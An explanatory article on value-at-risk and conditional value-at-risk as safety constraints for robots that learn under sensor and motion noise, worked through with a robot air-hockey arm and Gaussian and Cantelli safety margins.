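# Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Safety Constraints for Robots That Learn Under Noise

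## Robots, safety constraints and where the noise comes from

A safety constraint is a limit a robot must respect while it works, such as a distance from a wall, a height above a table or a speed near a person. A robot can rarely measure exactly how close it is to such a limit, because sensor readings contain errors and people move. Engineers use two risk measures, value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), to express the aim of staying safe with high probability as an inequality that a learning algorithm or a controller can check.

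The field's vocabulary is fairly settled. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines a hazard as a condition that may cause harm, a constraint as a requirement, and a violation as a failure to meet that requirement.

### A robot that learns beside a table edge

A robot's state at each moment, written s, consists of the angles and speeds of its joints and anything else that matters for the task, such as the position of a ball. The robot takes an action, for example setting a new speed for each joint, which leads to a new state. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and today it is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the robot improves its policy by trial and error. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward for useful results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

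A robot that learns by trial and error takes actions that nobody has checked in advance. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an introduction by the developers of one safe-learning method, explains that random exploration may break constraints, which on a physical robot often means a major system failure. Training in simulation removes part of the danger, but the policy often needs further practice on the real robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues trained a robot arm to score goals at air hockey. Its success rate was 87% in simulation and 12% on the real table. After 3,000 further attempts on the real arm, which took about 24 hours, it reached 71%. The arm had to respect its limits throughout those attempts, while its policy was still changing.

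Air hockey also supplies the running example. A robot arm holds a mallet, and the mallet must stay inside the edge of the table. Let the constraint function c(s) be the distance in centimetres by which the mallet overshoots the edge. It is positive beyond the edge, zero at the edge and negative inside, so the state is safe when

c(s) ≤ 0.

A mallet 4 cm inside the edge has c(s) = −4. Other limits fit the same form. If a robot must stay at least 50 cm from a person, c(s) is 50 minus the distance in centimetres. Real tasks need many such functions at once. The Robot Air Hockey Challenge was a competition that ended with matches between real arms. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 inequalities for a single arm. Most limit the angles and speeds of the joints. Five keep the mallet inside the table's boundaries and within 2 cm of the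 table's height.

### Noise and the terms that describe it

The arm computes c(s) from an estimate of where the mallet is, and the estimate is off by a random amount. Write w for this error, the noise, and X for the overshoot that the mallet really has:

X = c(s) + w.

Suppose an engineer recorded the error w ten thousand times. The mean is the average of these errors, and it is zero when errors towards the edge and away from it cancel out. The standard deviation measures how widely the errors scatter, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. In the running example, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 2 cm. The 95% quantile of the noise is the value that 95% of the errors stay at or below.

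Engineers most often describe noise with the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, because its mean and standard deviation define it completely. About 68% of Gaussian errors lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the 95% quantile is 3.3 cm. If the arm computes that the mallet is 4 cm inside the edge, the mallet is actually beyond the edge in about 2.3% of cases. This rises to 50% if the arm computes that the mallet is exactly at the edge.

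The bell curve falls off quickly on both sides but never reaches zero, so errors of 10 or 20 cm are extremely rare under this model but still possible. The distribution has unbounded support, which means that the range of values that can occur has no limit. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that there is no absolute bound on the size of a disturbance for this kind of noise.

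The error can also have a nonzero mean. On the real air-hockey arms, the challenge's organisers found a delay of roughly 40 milliseconds for gathering an observation, computing an action and executing it. A mallet moving towards the edge at one metre per second covers 4 cm in that time. Unless the controller compensates for the delay, the error has a mean of 4 cm in the direction of travel, twice the standard deviation in the example.

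### What "safe" can require

The constraint c(s) ≤ 0 can take several forms for a noisy robot, some much stricter than others. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks them as levels of safety, and *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the same forms side by side. Here, η is the confidence level and p = 1 − η is the allowed probability of violation.

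| Requirement | Formula | What it permits at the table edge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | X ≤ 0 at every step | No overshoot at any time |
| Chance constraint | P(X > 0) ≤ p, or equally P(X ≤ 0) ≥ η | An overshoot of any size, with probability at most p |
| Limit on expected cumulative cost | Average total cost per run ≤ d | Many or large overshoots in some runs, if other runs offset them |

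The hard constraint suits a robot whose state and limits the engineers know exactly. In their work on the constraint manifold, Liu and colleagues required it to hold in every state of every trial, both during and after learning. Even in a simulation with an accurate model of the arm, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and followed its commands with a small error.

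The hard constraint has no solution under Gaussian noise. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give the argument for a system that moves along a line. Whatever control the algorithm picks, the next random push has a positive probability of carrying the position out of any bounded region, even if the algorithm knows the dynamics perfectly. If the arm in the running example holds the mallet 10 cm inside the edge, which is five standard deviations, the probability of an overshoot is about one in 3.5 million per step. At 50 steps a second, that is about one overshoot in every 19 hours of play. A larger margin would make overshoots rarer but could not rule them out.

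One can object that this impossibility comes from the noise model, since real position errors on a table are bounded. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) acknowledges that engineers commonly use Gaussians for quantities they know to be bounded. If the largest possible error is known, the robot can satisfy the hard constraint by keeping the mallet at least that far inside the edge.

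The largest possible error is difficult to specify. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) says that known error bounds are uncommon in practice and that potentially unbounded errors arise naturally from two standard tools. These are Kalman filtering, which estimates a position from noisy readings, and simultaneous localization and mapping, with which a robot builds a map while finding its place in it. A bound large enough to be certain may also make the robot's behaviour overly restrictive or the control problem infeasible, which is the reason *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) gives for adopting a chance constraint instead.

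A chance constraint must specify both a probability and the period it covers. An episode in the air-hockey challenge has up to 500 steps, or ten seconds, so a policy with a 1% chance of overshooting at every step will overshoot five times on average in a full-length episode. An engineer who wants at most a 1% chance of any overshoot during the episode can divide that 1% equally among the steps, which allows a chance of one in 50,000 at each. Schiffer and Janson use this division, and the 1% limit holds whether or not the errors at different steps are independent. Under unbounded noise, however, the robot needs more room in a longer run because the worst error is larger.

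Industrial practice suggests how small p may have to be. According to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), applications in which people and robots share a workspace commonly aim for an average probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. Few overshoots at an air-hockey table would count as dangerous failures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a per-step allowance of 1% is far more than a factory would accept next to a person. Another weakness of the chance constraint is that it limits only how often the mallet crosses the edge, not how far, so a 1 cm overshoot counts the same as a 15 cm one.

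Most research on safe reinforcement learning has used a limit on expected cumulative cost. Each unsafe step in a run adds a cost, and the average total over many runs must stay below a budget d. This form is popular largely because learning algorithms handle averages easily, but an average can hide rare, severe failures. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a simple example with a budget of 25. If 90 runs out of 100 have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10. The policy meets the constraint even though one run in ten has a cost four times the budget. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, call this insensitivity to rare failures "expectation myopia".

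Tetteh and Fleming also measured policies trained with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so an ordinary check of the average would have caught them. The clearest failure hidden by the average came from an algorithm called constrained policy optimization on one of the tasks. Its average cost was 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It had also largely stopped doing the task, earning a reward of about 3 while the best algorithms earned about 25.

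*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a carefully chosen cost can make an expected-cost limit imply a chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. If every unsafe step costs 1, the average number of unsafe steps per run is at least as large as the probability that a run contains one, so keeping the average below 0.01 keeps the probability below 1%. But a robot can meet the 1% limit on probability and still exceed the limit on average cost. If it stays unsafe for 500 steps in one run out of a thousand, its probability of an unsafe run is only 0.1%, but its average cost is 0.5.

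It also matters what a stated probability refers to. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability over the randomness of learning, that the average cost stays within the budget, but an individual run may still exceed the budget.

### Sensor error, moving limits and learned limits

The symbol w stands for errors from different sources, and an engineer who mistakes one for another may make the robot too cautious or not cautious enough.

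In the running example, the noise comes from a sensor. The table doesn't move, but the estimated position of its edge varies. *ROSCOM*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, studies a similar case, in which an air-hockey arm may hit the table because its sensors give a randomly varying height for the surface. Better sensors reduce this kind of error, and so does combining many readings, unless they all share the same offset. In the simulated rounds of the air-hockey challenge, most teams filtered their observations, and the added observation noise then had little effect on their success. Losing track of the puck altogether did much more harm.

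A limit can also move, as when a person walks past a robot. The distance the robot must keep then depends on where the person will be a moment later, which the robot does not control. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) models a shared work cell in which the robot's own position has negligible uncertainty and the human's position follows a Gaussian distribution. A perfect camera would remove the error in the person's present position but not the uncertainty about their next step. Certifiable safety systems have dealt with this by assuming worst-case human motion at all times, which *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* criticises as highly conservative. Air currents that push a drone towards a wall create the same kind of uncertainty, because they change the real distance and not just the measured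 one.

The two sources often occur together. Liu and colleagues steered a simulated robot among ten obstacles that moved in circles at up to half the robot's top speed. Given the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot reached its target without a collision in all 1,000 episodes. When it had to estimate the velocities from noisy positions, the success rate fell to 93%, and when it treated the obstacles as stationary, the rate fell to 55%. With obstacles as fast as the robot, the three rates were 90%, 64% and 34%.

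Finally, the constraint function itself may be learned from data. Günster and colleagues explain that a limit may be too complicated to write down, take too much computation, or be hard to foresee before the robot starts work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats the cost function as unknown and replaces it with a learned one. The noise w is then the gap between the learned function and the true one. More data narrows this gap only where the data lie, and a robot that behaves well collects little experience near the limit. Günster and colleagues met this problem in training: as their robot became safer, new, uneventful experience pushed the old violations out of its limited memory. They had to store failures separately to keep the learned constraint from becoming too optimistic.

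## What value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk measure

A chance constraint limits a probability, but a controller works more easily with a number, here in centimetres, that must stay at or below zero. Value-at-risk (VaR) expresses the same constraint as such a number. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) gives a stricter constraint, which also depends on how far the mallet goes over the edge.

Both measures come from finance, where X is the money that a portfolio may lose. Banks used VaR so widely in the 1990s that regulators wrote it into their rules. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, one of which VaR lacks. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave a formula that made CVaR practical to compute. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking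 standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone) cites that decision as a precedent for robotics.

### Value-at-risk

The value-at-risk of X at confidence level η is the smallest number that X stays at or below with probability at least η:

VaR_η(X) = min { z : P(X ≤ z) ≥ η }.

If an engineer sorts 100 recorded overshoots from smallest to largest, the 95% VaR of the record is the 95th overshoot. In the running example, the arm computes that the mallet is 4 cm inside the edge, and the 95% quantile of the noise is 3.3 cm. The 95% VaR of X is then −4 + 3.3 = −0.7 cm, so the mallet is at least 0.7 cm inside the edge with 95% probability.

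The inequality VaR_η(X) ≤ 0 is the same statement as the chance constraint P(X ≤ 0) ≥ η. The proof takes two steps.

- Suppose the chance constraint holds. Then z = 0 is one of the numbers over which the definition takes the minimum, so the minimum is at most 0.
- Suppose the VaR is some number v ≤ 0. By definition P(X ≤ v) ≥ η. Every outcome with X ≤ v also has X ≤ 0, so P(X ≤ 0) is at least as large.

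A limit on VaR is equivalent to the chance constraint for every distribution of the noise, so neither accounts for the size of an overshoot.

### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR is the average of X over its worst fraction p of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses it as a minimum:

CVaR_η(X) = min over z of { z + E[(X − z)₊] / p }.

Here E stands for the average, and (X − z)₊ is the amount by which X exceeds z, or zero if it does not. The number z is a trial threshold. Raising z by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(X > z)/p times as much. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction p of outcomes lie above z, and it stops falling once z reaches the VaR. Putting z = VaR into the formula gives

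CVaR_η(X) = VaR_η(X) + E[(X − VaR_η(X))₊] / p.

The last term is never negative, so CVaR is never smaller than VaR. A robot with CVaR ≤ 0 therefore has VaR ≤ 0 and satisfies the chance constraint. However, a robot can satisfy the chance constraint and still have CVaR > 0, as the example below shows.

With the formula, an algorithm can compute CVaR without first finding the worst outcomes. To show that CVaR is at most zero, it needs only one z that brings the expression to zero or below, not the exact minimum. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, prove that an optimiser can treat z as one more variable and adjust it together with the decision. If the loss is a convex function of the decision, the whole expression is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. With a finite set of scenarios and a linear loss, the problem becomes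 a linear program, which standard software can solve at large scale. VaR has no comparable shortcut and can have many local minima. A neural-network policy is not convex in its parameters, so a learning robot has no guarantee of reaching a global optimum, but it can still tune z alongside the policy.

### Two robots with the same value-at-risk

Suppose robots A and B each overshoot the edge in 4% of their runs, A by 1 cm and B by 50 cm. In all other runs, both stop 10 cm short. The confidence level is 95%, so p = 0.05.

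| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of X over all runs | −9.56 cm | −7.6 cm |
| 95% VaR | −10 cm | −10 cm |
| 95% CVaR | −1.2 cm | 38 cm |

Both robots stop 10 cm short in 96% of runs, so the 95% VaR is −10 cm for both. The worst 5% of runs are the 4% with an overshoot and another 1% in which the robot stops 10 cm short. The CVaR is the average over these runs, which is (4 × 1 − 1 × 10)/5 = −1.2 cm for A and (4 × 50 − 1 × 10)/5 = 38 cm for B. Both robots satisfy the chance constraint, but only A satisfies CVaR ≤ 0.

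The minimisation formula gives the same result. For robot A, the expression equals 36.8 at z = −12, −1.2 at z = −10, −0.2 at z = −5 and 0.8 at z = 0. Either negative value is enough to prove that A passes.

Robot A passes partly because it stops well short in its safe runs. If it stopped only 3 cm short in those runs, its CVaR would be (4 × 1 − 1 × 3)/5 = 0.2, and it would fail even though its overshoots were the same. A CVaR limit of zero therefore lets runs that stop short offset overshoots within the worst 5% of runs.

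VaR is also unstable in this example. If the engineer raises the confidence level from 96% to 96.1%, robot B's VaR jumps from −10 to 50 cm. Its CVaR rises gradually, from 30 cm at 94% to 38 cm at 95% and 50 cm at 96%. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR always varies continuously with the confidence level. This continuity matters because the choice between 95% and 96% is often a matter of habit.

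### A common shorthand that passes robot B

Many papers define CVaR in shorthand as the average of X given that X ≥ VaR. For these two robots the VaR is −10, and X is at least −10 in every run, so the shorthand gives the plain average over all runs, which is −9.56 for A and −7.6 for B. A safety check based on this value would accept robot B.

Averaging only the runs strictly above the VaR errs in the other direction. It gives 1 for A and 50 for B, so it rejects A. According to Rockafellar and Uryasev, the correct value always lies between these two versions or equals one of them. All three agree if X has zero probability of exactly equaling its VaR, as with Gaussian noise or any other continuous distribution. When that probability is positive, the correct definition splits it, as it did above when it counted only 1 percentage point of the 96% of runs that stopped short.

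*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the shorthand as its definition, but follows it with a minimisation formula that is correct for any distribution. The difference is slight when CVaR is estimated from 1,000 runs that all have different overshoots, because the shorthand then averages 51 runs instead of 50. It becomes large when many runs share one value. This is common in safe reinforcement learning, where every run without a violation has a cost of exactly zero.

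### Coherence

A measure of risk is coherent if it has the four properties that Artzner and colleagues proposed. Write ρ(X) for the measure.

| Property | Formula | Meaning at the table edge |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A robot that never goes further out than another is not riskier |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a for a fixed number a | Moving the mallet 1 cm inwards lowers the risk by 1 cm |
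| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bX) = b ρ(X) for b ≥ 0 | Changing from centimetres to millimetres multiplies the risk by ten |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two errors together are at most as risky as the sum of their separate risks |

Safety margins come from translation invariance. If the noise does not depend on the state, then since X = c(s) + w, the requirement ρ(X) ≤ 0 becomes c(s) ≤ −ρ(w). The robot therefore has to keep a fixed distance ρ(w) from the limit.

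VaR has the first three properties but is not subadditive. Suppose a robot has two independent faults, a slipping joint and a camera that drops a frame. Each occurs in 4% of runs and pushes the mallet 10 cm outwards. Each fault has a 95% VaR of zero, because it does not occur in 96% of runs. But the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR of the combined push is 10 cm. An engineer who added the two separate VaRs would expect zero.

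The CVaR of each fault is 0.04 × 10/0.05 = 8 cm. For the combined push it is 10.3 cm, well below the sum of 16 cm. CVaR is subadditive in general, which follows from the minimisation formula. For any thresholds z₁ and z₂, the amount by which X + Y exceeds z₁ + z₂ is at most the excess of X over z₁ plus the excess of Y over z₂. Choosing the thresholds that minimise the formula for X and for Y then gives the inequality. The shorthand loses this property when the distribution has lumps. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows this with an example of two risky bonds. "Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR.

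Subadditivity lets designers set a separate risk limit for each part and add the limits to bound the total risk. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, objected that VaR does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities. If one team keeps the CVaR of the joint's error within 8 cm and another does the same for the camera's, the CVaR of the total error is at most 16 cm, whether or not the faults are independent. Chance constraints can be divided in a similar way, but each part must then meet a stricter probability. If each part exceeds its own limit with probability at most 2.5%, the total exceeds the sum of the limits with probability at most 5%. In the example, each fault would then need an allowance of 10 cm, or 20 cm in total.

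Whether VaR is subadditive also depends on the distribution. It is subadditive for jointly Gaussian errors at confidence levels of at least 50%, so this objection does not apply to the case engineers assume most often.

### The case for coherent measures in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that must decide how risky a robot is. Before the robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the damage it might do, and the size of the deposit measures the risk. They argue that any sensible rule for setting the deposit must satisfy six axioms. Four are the coherence properties. The fifth allows no diversification discount for two costs that always rise and fall together, and the sixth requires the same deposit for two robots with the same distribution of costs.

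Some robotics research has scored a controller by its average cost plus a multiple of the variance. This score violates monotonicity, the axiom that a controller should not score worse than another if its cost is never higher under any disturbance. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first controller's cost is never higher, but its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimised this score would choose the worse controller.

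One example against VaR compares two controllers under three disturbances, which have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first controller's losses are 1, 2 and 3, respectively, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and an enormous number. A robot that minimises VaR with an allowed tail of 30% compares 2 with 1.99 and picks the second controller, which causes a catastrophe 20% of the time. Minimising CVaR would pick the first. The example is stronger evidence against minimising VaR than against using it as a constraint. A constraint of VaR ≤ 2 would allow both controllers and leave the choice to the rest of the objective, but it would not exclude the catastrophe.

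Coherent measures also offer some protection against a wrong probability model. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure equals the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 95%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the engineer assumed. For robot B, the worst of these raises the overshoot's probability from 4% to 80%, and the average becomes 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 38 cm, which equals the CVaR computed earlier. A robot with CVaR ≤ 0 therefore stays inside the edge on average even if its faults are up to 20 times as common as assumed, though the probability of an overshoot could still rise far above 5%.

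Every measure that satisfies all six axioms is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different confidence levels. The plain average and the worst case both satisfy them, so the axioms alone do not single out CVaR. Robot B would pass under the average, while both robots would fail under the worst case. Someone must still decide how much weight to give the tail, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning this from how people judge risk in the application.

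They also doubt that subadditivity is appropriate in every application. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It cannot perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what adding their separate risks would mean. A similar problem arises with the air-hockey arm, because the same joint movements determine its distance from every limit.

### When the specification is a probability

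A more basic argument against preferring CVaR is that many safety requirements limit the probability of failure, as industrial targets for dangerous failures per hour do. If a certifier asks for at most one failure in a million hours, a VaR constraint at the matching level expresses that requirement exactly, while a CVaR constraint is stricter. Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but object to them for tasks with a range of possible costs.

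Much of the work that uses CVaR in robot controllers starts from a required probability of safety. Wang and colleagues set a minimum probability that a robot in a crowd avoids collision, and impose a CVaR constraint because satisfying it guarantees that probability. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a full-scale autonomous vehicle. It adopts CVaR because the probability requirement, called a chance constraint, makes the optimisation problem non-convex and too hard to solve. In both cases CVaR is stricter than the actual requirement, so it can rule out behaviour that the requirement allows. The version of robot A that stops 3 cm short meets the 95% requirement, but a CVaR constraint would force it to keep further back.

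CVaR adds nothing when the only record of a violation is yes or no. Let V be 1 if the mallet crosses the edge and 0 if it does not, and let q be the probability of crossing. If q is at most p, the VaR of V is 0 and the formula gives

CVaR_η(V) = q / p.

If q is larger than p, the CVaR is 1. Robots A and B both have q = 4%, so both have a CVaR of 0.8. The constraint CVaR_η(V) ≤ 0 would require q = 0, which is impossible under Gaussian noise. CVaR_η(V) ≤ 0.5 would require q ≤ 2.5%, which is a chance constraint with a different limit.

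A cost equal to the size of the overshoot, or zero if the run is safe, is more informative. It gives a CVaR of 0.8 cm for A and 40 cm for B. But this CVaR is also above zero whenever an overshoot is possible, so the engineer has to choose a positive budget in centimetres.

That decision requires units that show how bad a violation is. For this reason, Majumdar and Pavone insist that costs be expressed in money. Distances are less suitable, because 50 cm past a table edge is not necessarily 50 times as bad as 1 cm, and a robot that hits a wall cannot go past it. Changing from centimetres to millimetres doesn't affect whether the constraint is met, but changing the shape of the constraint function can. Suppose a robot must stay 50 cm from a person. It comes within 30 cm in 4% of runs and stays 110 cm away in the rest.

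| Constraint function, with d the distance in cm | Value in 4% of runs | Value in 96% of runs | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 − d | 20 | −60 | 4 (fails) |
| 50² − d² | 1,600 | −9,600 | −640 (passes) |

Both functions are positive in the same states, so the chance constraint gives the same result for either, but the robot fails the CVaR constraint under one and satisfies it under the other. Researchers use both functions. Wang and colleagues describe the squared distance as a common formulation, while Chang and colleagues build their constraint on the plain distance. An engineer who uses CVaR to limit severity should therefore choose a function that grows in proportion to the harm. One who uses it only to guarantee a probability can choose either, since CVaR ≤ 0 implies the chance constraint in both cases, but the choice changes how cautious the robot will be.

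### Conflicting conventions

The symbol α has opposite meanings in different papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper uses it for the confidence level, so α is 0.95 for a 95% requirement, while Majumdar and Pavone use it for the allowed tail, so α is 0.05. If a programmer passes 0.05 to software that takes a confidence level, the software averages the worst 95% of runs instead of the worst 5%. Robot B then passes because its CVaR comes out at −7.5 cm instead of 38 cm.

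Sign conventions also differ between papers. In Acerbi and Tasche, the variable is a profit, so low values are bad. Much of the work on robot controllers uses a function h that is non-negative on safe states, which corresponds to h = −c(s) in the notation used here. The dangerous outcomes are then in the lower tail, and the constraint becomes CVaR ≥ 0. Robot B has h = 10 in 96% of runs and h = −50 in 4%. The average of the lowest 5% is −38, so the robot correctly fails the constraint, but averaging the highest 5% by mistake would give 10 and the robot would pass.

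Changing the sign also turns the minimum in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula into a maximum. For the lower tail, CVaR is the largest value over z of z − E[(z − h)₊]/p. This expression is concave and has no minimum, but Chang and colleagues describe it as convex and minimize it. For robot B it equals −38 at z = 10, the correct answer, but −1,748 at z = 100, and it keeps falling as z grows. The error may be only in the printed derivation, since software that followed it literally would return no finite value and the engineers would notice. Averaging the wrong tail is harder to detect because the result looks plausible. A quick test is to run the software on robot B, where the correct answers are 38 for X and −38 for h.

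## How Gaussian noise turns a probability requirement into a fixed margin

When the noise does not depend on the state, a risk limit keeps the robot a fixed distance ρ(w) from the edge. For Gaussian noise w ~ N(μ, σ²), that distance is the mean μ plus a multiple of the standard deviation σ. This multiple, the margin multiplier, depends only on the confidence level.

The formulas use two functions that describe a standard Gaussian variable Z, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that Z is at most z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The inverse of Φ, written Φ⁻¹(η), gives the η-quantile of Z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64, because Z is at most 1.64 about 95% of the time.

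### The value-at-risk margin

The chance constraint is P(c(s) + w ≤ 0) ≥ η. Five steps remove the random variable.

1. Move c(s) to the other side: P(w ≤ −c(s)) ≥ η.
2. Subtract the mean from both sides and divide by the standard deviation, so that the noise becomes Z: P(Z ≤ (−c(s) − μ)/σ) ≥ η.
3. Write the probability as Φ: Φ((−c(s) − μ)/σ) ≥ η.
4. Apply Φ⁻¹ to both sides. The direction of the inequality stays the same because Φ always increases: (−c(s) − μ)/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(η).
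5. Solve for c(s):

c(s) ≤ −μ − σΦ⁻¹(η).

Each step also works in reverse, so the last line is equivalent to the chance constraint and involves no approximation.

In the running example, the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The mallet must stay 3.3 cm inside the edge at 95% confidence and 4.7 cm inside at 99%, so a mallet 4 cm inside passes at 95% and fails at 99%. The mean adds directly to the margin, so if the controller does not compensate for the delay, which shifts the error 4 cm towards the edge, the 99% margin becomes 8.7 cm.

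To check the original requirement, a controller would have to compute a probability at every step, either by integration or from samples. The new requirement compares c(s) with a number that the engineer computes once. If the noise is the same in every state, the inequality has the same form and gradient as c(s) ≤ 0, with the limit moved inwards, so an algorithm that can enforce the hard constraint c(s) ≤ 0 can enforce this one without modification. If the noise varies, for instance because a camera sees one end of the table more clearly, the margin varies too and the algorithm also needs the gradient of σ.

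The gain is larger in predictive control, where the controller plans several steps, carries out the first and then plans again. In *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control*, Sasfi, Padoan and colleagues (2026) estimate a Gaussian noise model for a linear system directly from recorded trajectories. They then use the model to turn a planning problem with chance constraints into a convex problem without random variables, which standard software solves reliably.

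### The conditional value-at-risk margin

Gaussian noise has no lumps, so its CVaR is simply the average of w above its VaR. Write w = μ + σZ and k = Φ⁻¹(η). The average is then

CVaR_η(w) = μ + (σ/p) × ∫ zφ(z) dz, with the integral running from k to infinity.

The slope of the bell curve makes this integral easy. Differentiating φ gives φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so zφ(z) is the rate at which the curve falls. Adding up the fall from k to infinity gives the whole height of the curve at k, which is φ(k). Requiring c(s) + CVaR_η(w) ≤ 0 then gives

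c(s) ≤ −μ − σφ(Φ⁻¹(η))/(1 − η).

Gu and colleagues use this derivation for the limits of their air-hockey arm. At 95%, the curve's height at 1.64 is 0.103, and dividing by 0.05 gives a multiplier of 2.06. The CVaR margin is therefore 4.1 cm. The mallet 4 cm inside the edge satisfies the 95% chance constraint but falls about a millimetre short of the CVaR constraint.

### Cantelli's inequality, for noise of unknown shape

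An engineer may know the mean and standard deviation of the errors but not the shape of their distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of the better-known Chebyshev inequality, still gives a margin. For any distance λ > 0,

P(w − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

The proof starts with an error for which w − μ ≥ λ. For any t ≥ 0, this error also has (w − μ + t)² ≥ (λ + t)². The probability of such an error is therefore at most the average of (w − μ + t)² divided by (λ + t)², which is (σ² + t²)/(λ + t)². Choosing t = σ²/λ minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

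To obtain the margin, set λ = −c(s) − μ, the distance from the average position to the edge, and require the right-hand side to be at most p. Solving for c(s) gives

c(s) ≤ −μ − σ√((1 − p)/p).

| Confidence level | VaR multiplier | CVaR multiplier | Cantelli multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |
| 99% margin in the running example | 4.7 cm | 5.3 cm | 19.9 cm |

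At 99%, the Cantelli margin is more than four times the Gaussian VaR margin. Applying the Cantelli margin at both edges of the table would reduce the mallet's usable width by almost 40 cm.

A smaller margin would not be safe for every distribution. Suppose the error is 19 cm in 1.1% of cases and −0.2 cm in the rest. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 2 cm, as in the running example. Any margin below 19 cm would let the mallet cross the edge in 1.1% of cases, more than the permitted 1%. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, cite the result that no bound using only the mean and variance can be tighter than Cantelli's, and a proof that, over all distributions with a given mean and variance, the worst VaR equals the worst CVaR. A robot that keeps the Cantelli margin therefore also satisfies the CVaR constraint, whatever the shape of its noise.

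If the noise is Gaussian, the Cantelli margin is much larger than necessary. For a 5% limit, it keeps the mallet 4.36 standard deviations inside the edge, so the mallet would cross the edge about once in 150,000 steps instead of the allowed once in 20. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) reject Cantelli's inequality for Gaussian disturbances for this reason in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*.

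### Gaussian CVaR is VaR at a higher confidence level

Under Gaussian noise, the VaR and CVaR margins differ only in the multiplier, so every CVaR constraint is identical to a VaR constraint at a higher level. The CVaR multiplier at 95% is 2.06, and Φ(2.06) is 0.98, so a 95% CVaR margin is the same as a 98% VaR margin. A 90% CVaR margin matches 96% VaR, and 99% CVaR matches 99.6% VaR.

In finance, the factor for this conversion is called the probability equivalent level of VaR and expected shortfall, or PELVE. It is how many times larger the tail probability must be for CVaR to equal the original VaR. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (Assa, Lin and Wang, 2022) reports a factor of about 2.5 for a Gaussian loss at a tail of 1%. The factor does not depend on the mean or the standard deviation, so it is the same for an accurate sensor and a poor one. The Basel Committee used almost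 exactly this factor when it replaced VaR at 99% with CVaR at 97.5%. For a bank with Gaussian losses, the multiplier on the standard deviation changes from 2.33 to 2.34, so the required capital hardly changes.

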